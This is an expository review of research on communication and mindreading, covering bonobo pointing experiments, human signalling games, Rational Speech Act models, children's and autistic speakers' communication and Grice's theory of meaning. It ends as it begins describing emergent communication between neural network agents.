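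Other researchers have obtained similar results with snake models elsewhere. *Information transfer efficiency differs in wild chimpanzees and bonobos* describes such tests on chimpanzees at Taï and bonobos at LuiKotale, and notes that most alarm-call studies take no position on whether callers attribute mental states. One experiment with a moving snake gives less support to the idea that callers inform others. According to *The motivation to inform others* (Taylor, Adue and colleagues, 2024), the chimpanzees called as much alone as in company, though they called more when close associates were present.

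Taylor and colleagues wanted to rule out the effect of earlier encounters with snakes, so they used a large mechanical spider of a kind that does not live in Budongo. They showed it to nine adult males, each alone, and then showed it again to five of them in company and the other four alone. The second time, the males in company looked at the spider for an average of 18.8 seconds out of a possible 30, and the solitary males for 9.75. The standardised difference was very large (d = 2.80) but only just significant (p = 0.046). The number of callers rose from two to three out of five among the males in company and fell from three to one out of four among the solitary males, but this difference was not significant.

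Past experience of similar spiders cannot explain why the males in company looked longer, and surprise is unlikely to explain it because males in both groups had seen the spider before. But none of the audiences had seen it, so the males may have been responding to the presence of others rather than to their ignorance of the spider. The researchers also could not assign the males at random. They put those most often found alone in the solitary group, and these males may be less inclined to signal anyway.

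### Pointing for an uninformed partner

Townrow and Krupenye used food instead of danger, which made it easier to control what a partner knew. Their subjects were three captive male bonobos named Nyota, Kanzi and Teco. Each sat across a table from an experimenter while a second experimenter hid food under one of three cups. The bonobo always saw where the food went. If the first experimenter found it, the bonobo got it.

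In the familiarisation trials, the first experimenter also watched the hiding and then uncovered the food without help. The bonobos could learn from this that he was cooperative and that they did not need to point if he knew where the food was. In the test trials, a barrier stood between him and the cups during the hiding. It was either opaque or had a window he could see through. After the second experimenter had removed the barrier, the first waited ten seconds, looked over the cups twice and wondered aloud where the food was. He did this in both conditions, whether or not the bonobo pointed. Each bonobo had 24 trials in which he knew where the food was and 24 in which he did not.

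The bonobos pointed more often when their partner was uninformed. Townrow and Krupenye report an odds ratio of 0.29 for informed compared with uninformed trials (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.67), so the odds of pointing were about 3.4 times as high when he was uninformed. At that ratio, a bonobo that pointed in half of the informed trials would point in just over three-quarters of the uninformed ones.

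They also pointed sooner when their partner was uninformed. The reported effect on response time is 1.51 (95% confidence interval 1.13 to 2.02). The shape of the interval suggests that this is a ratio, which would mean they took about 50% longer when he was informed. However, the plotted response times count trials without pointing as having the longest possible time. If the statistical model does the same, the speed result partly repeats the frequency result.

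The experiment rules out some explanations that the snake studies left open. There was no danger to frighten the bonobos, and their partner behaved the same way after the food was hidden in both conditions. Nyota, at least, was not just reaching for the food, because in an extra test he pointed more for an uninformed person than when nobody was there. When the bonobos pointed, they chose the right cup far more often than chance, so they kept track of both where the food was and what their partner had seen. The study tested only three animals, though, so it shows what some bonobos can do but gives little evidence of how common the ability is.

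Royka and Santos (2025), in *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*, accept that the bonobos were trying to influence their partner, but deny that this required representing him as ignorant. They imagine a prisoner chained in a dungeon, with the key lying outside the window. When a stranger walks by, the prisoner bangs on the window and points to the key. She has no idea what the stranger knows, but pointing can only help. Similarly, the bonobos may have had no view about what their partner knew when the barrier was opaque, and pointed to make the right choice more likely. When he had watched through the window, they could tell that he knew where the food was, so they didn't need to point.

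Under this explanation, the bonobos still do some mindreading, because they recognise when their partner is aware of something, but they have no concept of a mind that lacks information they have. Townrow and Krupenye argued in the original paper that the bonobos did not simply point by default and hold back for an informed partner, since they seldom pointed during familiarisation. But the partner had always seen the food in those trials, so Royka and Santos would also expect few points.

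To settle the matter, Royka and Santos want to know whether bonobos make predictions about an ignorant person. For example, a bonobo might expect him to look for information, or be surprised if he found food on his first try among 50 hiding places. A creature with no view of what he knows would have no particular expectation in either case.

In *Reply to Royka and Santos* (2025), Townrow and Krupenye agree that their experiment alone cannot exclude this explanation, and they support the proposed tests. They think the bonobos may already have made such a prediction, expecting that an uninformed partner was unlikely to find the food. They also cite studies in which apes seem to track what others believe, including false beliefs. If apes can represent a false belief, it would be odd if they could not represent ignorance. This makes Townrow and Krupenye's interpretation more plausible, but the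 support comes from other experiments.

Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, offers an explanation that doesn't involve mindreading. During familiarisation, the bonobos learned that food arrived without pointing when the experimenter had watched it being hidden. The trials with a window resembled familiarisation, so the bonobos may have continued as before. The trials with an opaque barrier looked different, so the bonobos may have relied on what they had learned from people in the past, that pointing brings food. Or they may have learned during the test that a partner who had to guess among three cups found the food only a third of the time.

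Townrow and Krupenye found no sign of learning during the test, which counts against the last suggestion but not the others. Tauzin's claim that the window trials were virtually the same as the lessons also seems too strong. The window trials had a barrier and a ten-second wait, just as the opaque trials did, and the bonobos had to tell a barrier with a window from one without. They could perhaps do this by noticing whether they could see the experimenter's face, without thinking about what he saw.

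Tauzin thinks a test of mindreading must be new to the animals, so that they cannot rely on past rewards. In an earlier experiment of this kind, he and his colleagues found that apes could change how they pointed but did not do so to inform someone who lacked information. Townrow and Krupenye think apes may have the ability without showing it in such tasks. In most experiments where apes point for food, the person already knows where it is and only needs to see a clear point, so apes have little reason to consider what anyone knows. Townrow and Krupenye see the familiarisation trials as necessary preparation because they gave the bonobos such a reason, while Tauzin sees them as training. A test with a new kind of obstacle, introduced after familiarisation and without further rewards, might satisfy both.

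Even if the bonobos represented their partner's ignorance, they may not have wanted to inform him. Townrow and Krupenye leave open whether apes try to change what a partner thinks or only what he does. A bonobo could realise that its partner doesn't know where the food is, infer that he will probably choose the wrong cup, and point to get him to choose the right one. It would then be using mindreading to serve a first-order intention. Suppose the partner, still ignorant, was already reaching for the right cup by chance. A bonobo that only wanted the food would have no reason to point, but one that wanted him to know where it was still would.

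## Two people who share no code

When the bonobos pointed at a cup, their partner already knew what pointing was for. Adults can sometimes communicate with even less in common. *Instantaneous Conventions* (Misyak, Noguchi and Chater, 2016) describes how two islanders in Tierra del Fuego held up large sticks and threw them aside when they met James Cook. Cook took this to mean that they came in peace, and the two sides were soon eating together on his ship.

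Throwing away a stick looks like disarming, so an observer can guess what the gesture means. To find out what people can do without such help, experimenters have built games in which players can't use words, pictures or familiar gestures.

### Showing that a movement is a signal

*Signalling signalhood and the emergence of communication* (Scott-Phillips, Kirby and Ritchie, 2009) describes the Embodied Communication Game, in which the main difficulty is working out whether the other player is signalling. The receiver in Lewis's signalling game never has to do this. Two players sit at separate computers, and each moves a stick man around a box of four squares. Each square is red, blue, green or yellow at random, and colours can repeat. The players see both stick men move, but each sees only the colours in their own box. At least one colour always appears in both boxes, and the players score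 a point if they finish on the same colour. A pair's final score is its longest run of points, so occasional luck doesn't help much. The stick men can only move from the centre of one square to the centre of another, so players can't trace letters.

Twelve pairs played for 40 minutes after a short practice. All the players were fluent in a language, but five pairs never managed to communicate, and their best runs were between 3 and 7. The other seven had runs of between 14 and 83. Five of these seven developed a code in roughly this way:

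1. Both players settle on a default colour, usually red, and go straight to it whenever they have it.
2. A player who has no red square does something odd, such as moving back and forth along one side of the box.
3. The other player notices and chooses a different colour, despite having red.
4. After some misses they settle on the same second colour, say blue, and the odd movement comes to mean "blue".
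5. They quickly agree on movements for the last two colours, and can then propose colours to each other until they find one they share.

At the third step, the second player knows there is a message but has only a rough idea of what it is. Moving back and forth is a poor way to reach a square, so the player looks for another reason. This works because each player expects the other to go straight to red.

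In a second version, 12 new pairs could not score on the same colour in two consecutive rounds. Always choosing red no longer worked, although any of the finished codes would still have worked. Only two pairs succeeded. Scott-Phillips and colleagues report the difference from the first version as significant (p = 0.035), but Fisher's exact test, which suits such small numbers better, gives about 0.09.

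The partners' reactions are more informative. Across both versions, 17 of the 24 pairs included a player who seemed to be trying to show that a movement was a signal. The partner caught on in all six of the pairs that already had a default colour, but in only three of the 11 that did not. However, Scott-Phillips and colleagues counted any repetitive movement in two successive rounds as an attempt to signal, unless it just showed that a player had several squares of one colour, so some of the eight failures may have been fidgeting not meant as a message.

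In *Simulating the Real Origins of Communication*, Blythe and Scott-Phillips (2014) argue that probably only humans can signal that they are signalling. The game can't establish that, since no other species has played it. It does show that even people often fail to do this when they have no shared expectation to depart from.

### One token, two opposite messages

Misyak and colleagues designed a game in which players could easily recognize a signal but had almost nothing to signal with. A sender and a receiver look at three boxes from opposite sides. Each box contains a banana or a scorpion, and only the sender can see which. The sender can put white tokens on boxes, and the receiver then opens boxes with axes, one per box. They want as many bananas as possible and no scorpions. Shadows on the ground show how many bananas there are, but sometimes a wall hides the shadows from the receiver.

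When there was one banana and one token, senders nearly always marked the banana. Other trials had two bananas and one scorpion. If a sender with one token marks a banana, the receiver has to guess where the other banana is. If the sender marks the scorpion, using the token to mean "avoid this" instead of "take this", the receiver can open the two unmarked boxes and get both bananas.

In the first experiment, 22 students played 64 trials each, with a new anonymous partner every time. In the second, 16 senders and 16 receivers worked in separate sessions and never learned how any trial turned out. The table shows the percentage of trials with two bananas in which senders marked the scorpion.

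| What the players had | With live partners | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Two tokens, two axes | At most 2% | 0% |
| One token, two axes | 91% | 56% |
| One token, two axes, shadows hidden from receiver | 48% | 23% |
| One token, one axe | 32% | 38% |

Receivers with live partners followed a similar pattern. Without feedback they were less sure of themselves, opening the two unmarked boxes in 45% of the trials where senders most often marked the scorpion.

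Here, as in the bottleneck game, a signal can carry more information without being more valuable. Before the signal, the scorpion could be in any of three boxes. Marking a banana rules out one box and conveys 0.58 bits, while marking the scorpion shows which box it is in and conveys 1.58 bits. The extra bit can help a receiver with two axes get a second banana, but it doesn't help a receiver with only one, and in that case most senders went back to marking a banana.

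A code could in principle contain all this, since it would need only 16 rules, one for each combination of tokens, axes, bananas and walls. But nobody had taught the players such a code, and in the first experiment marking the scorpion was already the most common choice on the first trial that called for it. People can use a signal correctly before it has any history by considering what the other person knows and can do.

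### Three faces and one word

People who share a language still have to do some of this work, because words often leave several possibilities open. *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012) proposed a mathematical account of how they do it, now known as the Rational Speech Act model. The model's listener imagines a speaker who chooses her words to inform a simpler listener.

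Goodman and Frank illustrate it with three faces in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*. One face is plain, one has glasses, and one has glasses and a hat. A speaker says, "My friend has glasses," and the listener has to work out which face is the friend's.

The calculation assumes that each face is equally likely to be the friend's, that the speaker can say only "glasses" or "hat", and that both words take equal effort. The speaker chooses each word with a probability proportional to P^α, where P is the probability that the simpler listener would give to the right face after hearing that word, and α, set to 1 here, measures how strongly she favours the more informative word.

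1. **The literal listener.** He knows only what the words mean. "Glasses" rules out the plain face, so he gives the other two 1/2 each. If he heard "hat", he would be certain of the face with the hat.
2. **The speaker.** If her friend has only glasses, "glasses" scores 1/2 and "hat" scores 0, so she always says "glasses". If her friend has both, "glasses" scores 1/2 and "hat" scores 1. She therefore says "glasses" with probability ½ ÷ (½ + 1) = 1/3, and "hat" with probability 2/3.
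3. **The listener who models her.** He combines these probabilities with the equal chances of the faces. The face with only glasses gets 1/3 × 1 = 1/3, and the face with both gets 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. Dividing each by their sum, 4/9, gives 3/4 and 1/4.

| | Plain | Glasses | Glasses and hat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal listener, after "glasses" | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Probability that the speaker would say "glasses" | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
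| Listener who models the speaker | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

The sentence means the same to both listeners. The second favours the face without a hat because a speaker who meant the other face would probably have said "hat".

Most of this shift would happen even if the speaker weren't trying to be informative. Suppose she picked at random from the words that were true of her friend. She would say "glasses" half the time for the face with both and always for the face with only glasses, so the listener would assign them probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. Only the step from 2/3 to 3/4 comes from assuming that she considers what a listener would conclude.

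Goodman and Frank extend the model to listeners who are unsure what a speaker is trying to convey. If someone says her kettle cost $1,000, the listener weighs how unlikely that price is against the chance that she is expressing annoyance, and concludes that the kettle probably just cost too much.

### Agreeing without a discussion

This kind of nested reasoning doesn't easily explain why people mark the scorpion. Suppose a receiver starts by assuming that a token marks food. A sender who models him will mark a banana, and a receiver who models that sender will open the marked box. More rounds don't change these choices, although both players would do better with the opposite code.

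Nick Chater, Jennifer Misyak and their colleagues propose an alternative called virtual bargaining. Each person asks, "What would we agree to do if we could talk about it?" and then does their part. Two players with one token and two axes would obviously agree to mark the scorpion. If a wall hid the shadows, they would have trouble agreeing on that rule, because the receiver couldn't tell when it applied. They don't need to work out what each thinks the other thinks, as long as they imagine the same agreement.

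The nested model can also explain the reversal if the receiver is unsure what the token means. Suppose he thinks senders are equally likely to mark food or scorpions. If he sees a token on the left-hand box, he should give that box a 1/2 probability of holding the scorpion and each of the others 1/4, because a sender who marks scorpions has only one place to put the token, while one who marks bananas has two. A sender who anticipates this will mark the scorpion. The same reasoning works whenever the receiver starts out less than two-thirds confident that tokens mark food. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out nested reasoning, though virtual bargaining reaches the answer more directly.

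Virtual bargaining also needs some mindreading. Both players have to know what the receiver can see, and neither has a reason to keep to an imaginary agreement unless they expect the other to keep to it too. Its supporters can reply that people who think of themselves as "we" don't predict each other's choices separately. But someone playing with a small child or a distracted partner would have to consider whether that person would think of the same agreement.

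Arjen Stolk, Lennart Verhagen and Ivan Toni, in *Conceptual Alignment* (2016), place less weight on either kind of reasoning. They argue that people understand each other when their concepts of the situation align, and that people keep adjusting these concepts as they interact. A signal gets its meaning from this shared, changing background. For instance, the odd movement in the stick-man game first meant "not red" and later "blue", because the players' history had changed.

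Stolk and colleagues supported this idea in 2014 by recording brain activity in pairs of people who were inventing signals. Activity in the partners' right temporal lobes synchronised only in pairs with a shared history of communicating, and on a timescale that did not follow the individual signals. This counts against the view that each signal simply triggers a learned association. It also fits mutual modelling, since people who model each other well should come to see the situation in the same way.

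People can be aligned without mindreading. Two colleagues may both take "the usual place" to mean the same café without either thinking about what the other takes it to mean. If alignment is enough for understanding, mutual modelling is one way to achieve it, and may matter most when people have misunderstood each other. For example, if one colleague ends up alone at the café, they have to consider which place the other had in mind.

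### When adults ignore a partner's view

Adults don't always use what they know about each other. In *Taking Perspective in Conversation* (2000), Boaz Keysar and colleagues seated a speaker and a listener on opposite sides of a set of shelves. Some compartments were closed on the speaker's side, so only the listener could see into them. The speaker might ask for "the small candle" when the listener could see three candles, the smallest of them in a closed compartment. The listener could have worked out that the speaker didn't mean that one. But listeners often looked at the hidden candle first, and some reached for it. Keysar and colleagues concluded that listeners start from their own point of view and use mutual knowledge mainly to correct mistakes.

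Joy Hanna, Michael Tanenhaus and John Trueswell replied in 2003 that the hidden candle had an unfair advantage because it fitted the words better than the one the speaker meant. When they tested listeners with hidden and shared objects that fitted a description equally well, listeners favoured the shared object from very early on, though they still paid some attention to the hidden one. This suggests that people use the other person's perspective straight away, as one piece of evidence among several, and that a much better fit with the words can outweigh it.

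The scorpion game is further evidence of this. Misyak and colleagues emphasise that senders marked the scorpion much less often when the wall hid the shadows. But senders with live partners still marked it in 48% of those trials, although the receiver couldn't know that there were two bananas. The senders may have forgotten what the receiver couldn't see, or carried over a habit from other trials.

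These lapses are evidence against the view that people model each other fully every time they speak, but they are not evidence that people can't. Skipping this modeling usually does little harm, because people talking face to face can mostly see the same things, and a listener who picks up the wrong candle soon finds out.

### Whether people do the calculation

Frank and Goodman tested their model by showing people three coloured shapes and asking them to bet on which one a speaker meant by a word such as "blue". The model's predictions correlated almost perfectly with the bets (r = 0.99). The correlation was still strong (r = 0.87) without the cases where the word settled the answer or ruled one out.

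In *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues noticed that only about 17% of the original trials could be solved by reasoning about the speaker. In most of the others, the word either identified the object by itself or left an ambiguity that no reasoning could remove. They repeated the experiment with about 1,100 listeners, each of whom answered one question, and compared the model with a simpler one that used only the word's meaning and which objects stood out. The simpler model fitted slightly but significantly better (r = 0.89 against 0.87).

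The most important displays were similar to a set containing a blue boot, a blue mitten and a green boot. If the objects are equally likely beforehand, the Rational Speech Act model predicts that 60% of listeners who hear "blue" will choose the blue boot, because a speaker who meant the mitten would probably have said "mitten". In fact, 49% chose the boot and 51% the mitten. Speakers said "blue" 32% of the time when they meant the blue boot but only 6% when they meant the mitten, so if the objects were equally likely, listeners who chose the boot would have been right more than four times in five.

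A single question in an online survey gives people little reason to think hard. Practice helps some of them, but *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks* reports that at most about 40% of people with experience of such games show this kind of reasoning. People can also succeed for other reasons. In *High Performance on a Pragmatic Task*, Mayn and Demberg (2023) asked participants how they had chosen and found that biases in the materials of earlier studies had inflated scores.

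Even a perfect fit wouldn't show how people reach their answers. Suppose listeners gave the face with only glasses a probability of 5/6 instead of 3/4. The model yields 5/6 if α is 2, so that the speaker favours informative words more strongly. It also yields 5/6 if α stays at 1 and the listener goes one round deeper, modelling a speaker who models the listener from step 3. The answer therefore wouldn't show how deep the mindreading went. It also wouldn't exclude a rule of thumb that involves no mindreading, such as "choose the face with the fewest extras", whether the answer came from a person or a language model.

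Goodman and Frank present the model as an account of what problem listeners solve, and leave open how they solve it. *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* raises the possibility that people reason through unfamiliar cases but rely on stored results for familiar expressions. For example, a listener may once have worked out why "some" suggests "not all", and now remember the result.

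Better evidence comes from changing what listeners believe about the speaker while keeping her words the same. In one experiment described by Goodman and Frank, a speaker said that some of a set of letters had cheques inside. How strongly listeners inferred that some letters had no cheque depended on whether she had been able to look in every envelope. *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation* (Mayn, Loy and Demberg, 2025) compared child and adult speakers and found that listeners' interpretations depended on how well they thought the speaker could reason. A rule based only on the words and the objects would give the same interpretation whatever listeners believed about the speaker.

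## Young children and autistic speakers

Adults who doubt that a speaker can reason well may read less into her words, but they don't conclude that she means nothing by them. A three-year-old who asks for juice surely means something. Grice's analysis seems to imply otherwise, because it requires thoughts about other people's thoughts that a three-year-old may be unable to have. The objection has three premises:

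1. Communicating in Grice's sense requires thoughts about thoughts, nested four deep on Sperber's count.
2. Young children can't have such thoughts.
3. Young children mean things by what they say and do.

These can't all be true, and few people would give up the third. In a passage that Moore quotes, Grice worried that he had described "too sophisticated a state to be found in a language-destitute creature". This was awkward for him because he hoped to explain the meaning of words by intentions that people could have without words.

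### How the levels multiply

Sperber's four levels come from Grice's first two clauses alone. Attempts to repair the analysis added more, starting in 1964, when P. F. Strawson described a kind of case that satisfies Grice's clauses but shouldn't count as meaning.

Suppose Mary wants Peter to believe that her cottage has mice. She knows he is watching her through the window and thinks she hasn't noticed him. She tears a hole in a bag of flour and leaves it on the floor. Peter sees that she is faking evidence for him to find, but he trusts her, and reasons that she wouldn't want him to believe there were mice unless there were some. He comes to believe it because he recognises that she intends him to, as she planned. Like the bridge player with his not quite natural smile, Mary satisfies Grice's clauses without communicating openly, because she hides her intention that Peter see through the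 trick.

Strawson added a clause requiring the speaker also to intend the hearer to recognise *that* intention. Schiffer then constructed cases with the same kind of deception one level higher. Each such repair adds two mental states that the hearer has to grasp, raising the total from four to six to eight. Schiffer's own solution, mutual knowledge, has infinitely many levels, and nobody could finish thinking them if each level were a separate thought.

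Grice's ban on hidden intentions stops the regress without adding any levels, since a speaker can lack an intention without thinking about it. Another solution is to deny that mutual knowledge consists of thoughts. Two people who face each other across a table with a candle on it are in a position to work out that each sees the candle, that each knows the other sees it, and so on. Moore suggests that being in this position is enough, even for a child who couldn't work this out. Lewis also required the two people to be able to draw the inferences themselves.

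Neither solution removes the original four levels, but only the hearer has to represent all four. The speaker has to have the outermost state, which is her own intention, but she doesn't have to think about it, so speaking takes one level fewer than understanding.

### What children can do

In the usual test for a concept of belief, children hear a story in which a boy puts some chocolate in a cupboard and leaves, and his mother moves it while he is away. The children have to say where he will look for it. In harder tests, they have to say what one character thinks another character thinks. The last three rows of the table give results from Perner and Wimmer (1985) and Liddle and Nettle (2006), as Moore reports them.

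| Mental states nested in the question | Result |
|---|---|
| One (a false belief) | Most children under about four fail |
| Two (a belief about a belief) | Six-year-olds pass, five-year-olds don't |
| Three | Ten- and eleven-year-olds do slightly better than chance |
| Four | Ten- and eleven-year-olds do no better than chance |

If these tests measure what communication requires, few children could understand "There's a biscuit in the tin" before they left primary school.

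Yet children seem to care about being understood long before they pass such tests. In 2010 Gerlind Grosse and colleagues reported that infants correct an adult who misunderstands their request, even when they get what they wanted. Researchers who study chimpanzees infer the goal of a gesture from what makes the animal stop. By the same reasoning, these infants wanted more than the object, and probably wanted the adult to know what they had asked for. They may also have had a practical reason, since an adult who misunderstands now could bring the wrong thing next time. Even so, they would have to distinguish getting the object from being understood.

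Older children can also do the opposite and help someone without letting her know. Grosse, Scott-Phillips and Tomasello (2013), in *Three-year-olds hide their communicative intentions in appropriate contexts*, told three- and five-year-olds that an adult was looking for a toy but wanted to find it by herself. Children of both ages often made the toy easier to see while hiding what they were doing, like the dinner guest who puts her empty glass where her host will notice it. Grosse and colleagues conclude that by age three, children can separate the intention to inform someone from the intention that she recognise that intention.

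That may credit the three-year-olds with too much. A child could want the adult to see the toy but not see who moved it, without thinking about what she thinks the child intends. But the result shows that children treat open and hidden help differently at an age when most fail the chocolate test. Either the story tests underestimate them, or telling open help from hidden help requires fewer than Sperber's four levels.

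Another experiment suggests that young children don't work out every message from the speaker's intentions. In *Three-year-olds understand communicative intentions without language, gestures, or gaze* (Moore, Liebal and Tomasello, 2013), 96 three-year-olds looked for a hidden toy. A switch in the middle of the room set off a light and a sound behind the hiding place. When an experimenter deliberately pressed the switch after a training session to show where the toy was, only a minority of the children used this clue, despite the paper's title. Children also understand a pointing finger before they understand an arrow or a replica used for the same purpose. If they started from the thought that someone was openly trying to inform them, the method should matter less. Perhaps they begin with a few bodily signs, such as pointing and speech, and learn only later that any action can be used to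 communicate.

### A special capacity for understanding

Sperber and Wilson accept the four levels and reject the second premise. They argue that people have an innate capacity for understanding utterances that is part of their mindreading but has its own shortcuts. A hearer assumes that what someone openly tells him is worth his attention. He considers possible interpretations in the order they come to mind and stops at the first that is relevant enough. If a father pushes a bowl of soup towards his daughter and says "It's hot", she thinks of the soup before the weather and settles on that interpretation.

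In *Metarepresenting in communication* (2023), Mussavifard points out that this procedure may produce a thought about what the speaker means without using any such thoughts along the way. That makes it easier to believe that a toddler could follow it, but it also means that a toddler's success is no evidence that she has the nested thoughts. Moore objects that positing a special capacity only stipulates that evolution solved the problem at some point, without explaining how children solve it.

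Scott-Phillips defends the nesting more directly. In the International Cognition and Culture Institute's *'Speaking Our Minds' Book Club* (2015), he writes that most researchers find it intuitive that such thoughts are difficult, and so look for an account of communication that does without them. He rejects the intuition instead of the theory. Story tests may well be hard for reasons besides nesting. A child has to keep several characters apart and follow long sentences about them, whereas in a conversation she is one of the two people involved. This explains why children might fail the tests despite having the ability, but it doesn't show that they have it. For that, Scott-Phillips cites experiments on infants. He concedes that there is still no good experimental evidence for one of the four things he is looking for, which is recognition of what a speaker wants to convey.

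Experiments that do not ask children questions suggest that somewhat younger children have a concept of belief. Onishi and Baillargeon reported in 2005 that 15-month-olds look longer when a person with a false belief searches in the right place, as if they had expected her to get it wrong. One-year-olds also intervene more often when an adult is about to look for an object in the wrong place than when she knows where it is. Not everyone accepts that such infants represent beliefs. If they do, that answers the objection that Gricean communication needs a concept they lack, but not the objection about nesting, because attributing a false belief involves only one level.

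Sperber has also suggested why a young child might need fewer levels than an adult. The outer levels allow a hearer to understand a message without accepting it. An older boy whose sister says there is a wolf in the cellar can understand that she wants him to believe it and still not believe it. A small child who trusts whoever is speaking can do without these levels, because he simply believes there is a wolf.

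### Addressing someone and then showing what one wants

Moore thinks that Grice's analysis demands less than the first premise says. He first argues that it doesn't require the concept of belief. A forager who points out tubers to another may want him to believe there are tubers, but she may equally want him to see them, attend to them, or just turn his eyes towards them. Wanting him to turn his eyes requires no concept of a mental state. She is still trying to get a response from him and intends him to recognise this, so Moore counts her act as Gricean. He admits that deception may need the concept of belief. Much ordinary talk seems to need it too, since nobody can direct another person's eyes to tubers that were there yesterday, and two-year-olds already talk about things that are out of sight.

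To remove the nesting, Moore considers what the forager would have to work out if her companion were some way off with the digging stick. She could walk over and take it, but that is tiring and might anger him. She could point at the ground, but he may not be looking. If she jumps up and down, he may not realise that she wants something from *him*, and if she only catches his eye, he won't know what she wants. That leaves Moore's pair of first-order intentions, to catch his eye and then to point, and she only has to understand that pointing won't work unless he sees it.

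This account predicts what such a creature will do when communication fails. If its audience hasn't seen the gesture, the creature should try harder to get attention. If the audience saw the gesture but misunderstood it, the creature should try a different one. A creature that had only learned a fixed routine would have no reason to respond differently in the two cases.

Battich (2018), in *Are Non-Human Primates Gricean?*, objects that someone can perform the two acts without communicating. Suppose someone keeps hitting you, and you look him in the eye and then move out of his reach. You have caught his attention and then done something to stop him, but you haven't told him to stop. Battich thinks that to exclude this case, Moore has to say that the first act is meant to make the audience recognise the intention behind the second, which brings back the nesting.

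Moore has a partial answer. Moving out of reach works whether or not the other person responds, but pointing works only if they do. A speaker who addresses someone because her gesture needs his response has planned the two acts together, as a cook does when heating the pan before adding the egg. The hearer's side is harder to explain, because he must somehow take the gesture as the thing he has been asked to attend to. If that does require nesting, Battich's wording contains three mental states (she *intends* him to *recognise* that she *intends* him to do something), one fewer than Sperber's.

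Battich also objects that a hearer who looks at the ground when someone points at it may just be responding to a learned association, using a code without grasping anyone's purpose. A single successful exchange can't rule this out. The infants who corrected an adult after getting the object they wanted are better evidence, because a routine for getting objects should have ended when the object arrived. But their corrections also raise a problem for Moore, since it is hard to describe what the infants still wanted without mentioning the adult's understanding.

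If Moore is right, children could learn to nest thoughts by talking. A child who can say "Ann saw the snake" could learn to put that sentence inside another, as in "Bill saw that Ann saw the snake", and then add further levels. Language would then let her keep track of relationships that she could not represent before. The ten-year-olds who fail at four levels of nesting would not be evidence against Grice, because they would have been communicating for years with much simpler intentions.

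Mussavifard doubts that intentions of any complexity are enough. People generally infer someone's goal from what her action achieves or is about to achieve. If she hits a nut with a stone, for example, they can see that she is trying to open it. Pointing has no such visible result, so a child who is good at understanding goals could still be puzzled by an extended finger. He proposes that children start with a basic concept of an action that stands for something else, and that thinking about mental states may have grown out of thinking about such public signs. This would fit children's difficulty with the light switch, which they had no reason to regard as standing for anything.

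### Commitments instead of intentions

Mussavifard places Bart Geurts among those who think that language makes mindreading possible, and not the reverse. Geurts holds that people communicate by taking on commitments to one another, and he denies that communication is basically a matter of conveying mental states. A girl who tells her brother that the biscuits are in the tin commits herself to their being there. He can rely on this when he decides what to do, and he can complain if the tin is empty. On this view, neither has to think about what the other believes, and children can learn to talk about beliefs later, once they can talk about what people have said.

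This view explains the case of Mary and the mice without adding another level of intention. Mary has left evidence for Peter but hasn't committed herself to anything, so if there are no mice, he can't accuse her of telling him there were. The view also fits the case of the poker player who says "check" by mistake but has still checked.

The difficulty is saying which performances commit anyone. A girl who says "The biscuits are in the tin" in her sleep, or as a line in a school play, has made no commitment to her brother. The natural explanation is that she didn't intend to tell him anything, and a Gricean will say that commitment depended on this intention all along. Geurts could reply that children learn which performances count as they learn the rules of a game, by being corrected. That is plausible for a four-year-old, but less so for a one-year-old who points at a dog, since nobody holds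 her to anything.

### Autistic speakers

Children eventually acquire the abilities that, according to the objection, they lack, so one could treat their early communication as an incomplete version of the adult kind. Competent adult speakers who never acquired those abilities would be a harder case for Grice. In *Meaning Theory and Autistic Speakers* (2003), Kathrin Glüer and Peter Pagin argued that such speakers exist. Some autistic people speak their language well enough to count as competent, yet fail false-belief tests and seem to barely understand what a belief is. Grice's speakers intend their hearers to form beliefs, and Lewis's have expectations about what others believe. If the people Glüer and Pagin describe mean what they say, both theories require too much of speakers.

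A Gricean could answer that these people's words have meaning because other speakers, who do have the right intentions, maintain the language, but this explains only sentence meaning. When a woman tells her doctor where it hurts, her sentence has a meaning in English, but she also means that it hurts there. It would be strange to deny this because she failed a false-belief test.

It is less certain that any of these speakers lack the concept of belief. Banerjee and Watling (2005) note that autistic people without intellectual disabilities often do well on the standard tests, so the argument against Grice has to rest on the particular speakers who fail them, not on autism in general. Banerjee and Watling also consider the tests too easy to measure more complex thinking about minds, since most children pass them by five or six. Passing therefore does not show that an autistic speaker, or a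 six-year-old, can manage Sperber's four levels.

Failing a test doesn't prove that someone lacks the concept either. To answer correctly, a child has to follow the story and hold back the first answer that comes to mind, which is where the chocolate really is. Young autistic children who score higher on such tests also tend to score higher on tests of planning and self-control, even after researchers adjust for age and general ability. But difficulty with these skills can't explain every failure, because some of the children do badly on the belief tests even though their planning and self-control are intact.

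More recent research casts doubt on the idea that autistic people communicate badly. The sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, argued in 2012 that misunderstandings between autistic and non-autistic people run in both directions, which he called the "double empathy problem". Catherine Crompton and colleagues tested this in 2020 by having adults pass a story along chains of eight people. Chains of autistic people kept as many details as chains of non-autistic people, while mixed chains lost more. In a larger replication with 311 people in 2025, they found no difference between mixed and unmixed chains. Neither study supports the idea that autistic people are poor at informing one another.

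These results strengthen Glüer and Pagin's premise that autistic speakers can communicate competently, but they don't show how the speakers do it. The argument needs speakers who communicate competently and also fail false-belief tests, and the people who take part in a study like Crompton's may be the ones who would pass.

Even if such people exist, the argument counts mainly against versions of Grice's analysis that require a concept of belief. Moore's version requires a speaker to understand what others are trying to do and what they have noticed, which a person could do while failing every false-belief test. To refute it, critics would have to find competent speakers who can't tell whether anyone is attending to them or what anyone wants.

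## Artificial agents that develop their own signals

Computer programs may be better candidates than people for communicators that know nothing about minds. Two neural networks can start with random settings, no words and no information about each other, and develop a shared code if a training program rewards them for doing a task together. Researchers call this emergent communication and call the networks "agents", a term that doesn't imply they have intentions.

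### How two networks come to exchange symbols

Most of these experiments are versions of Lewis's signalling game. Angeliki Lazaridou, Alexander Peysakhovich and Marco Baroni published an influential version with photographs in 2017, which Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, rebuilt and examined. Each round has five steps:

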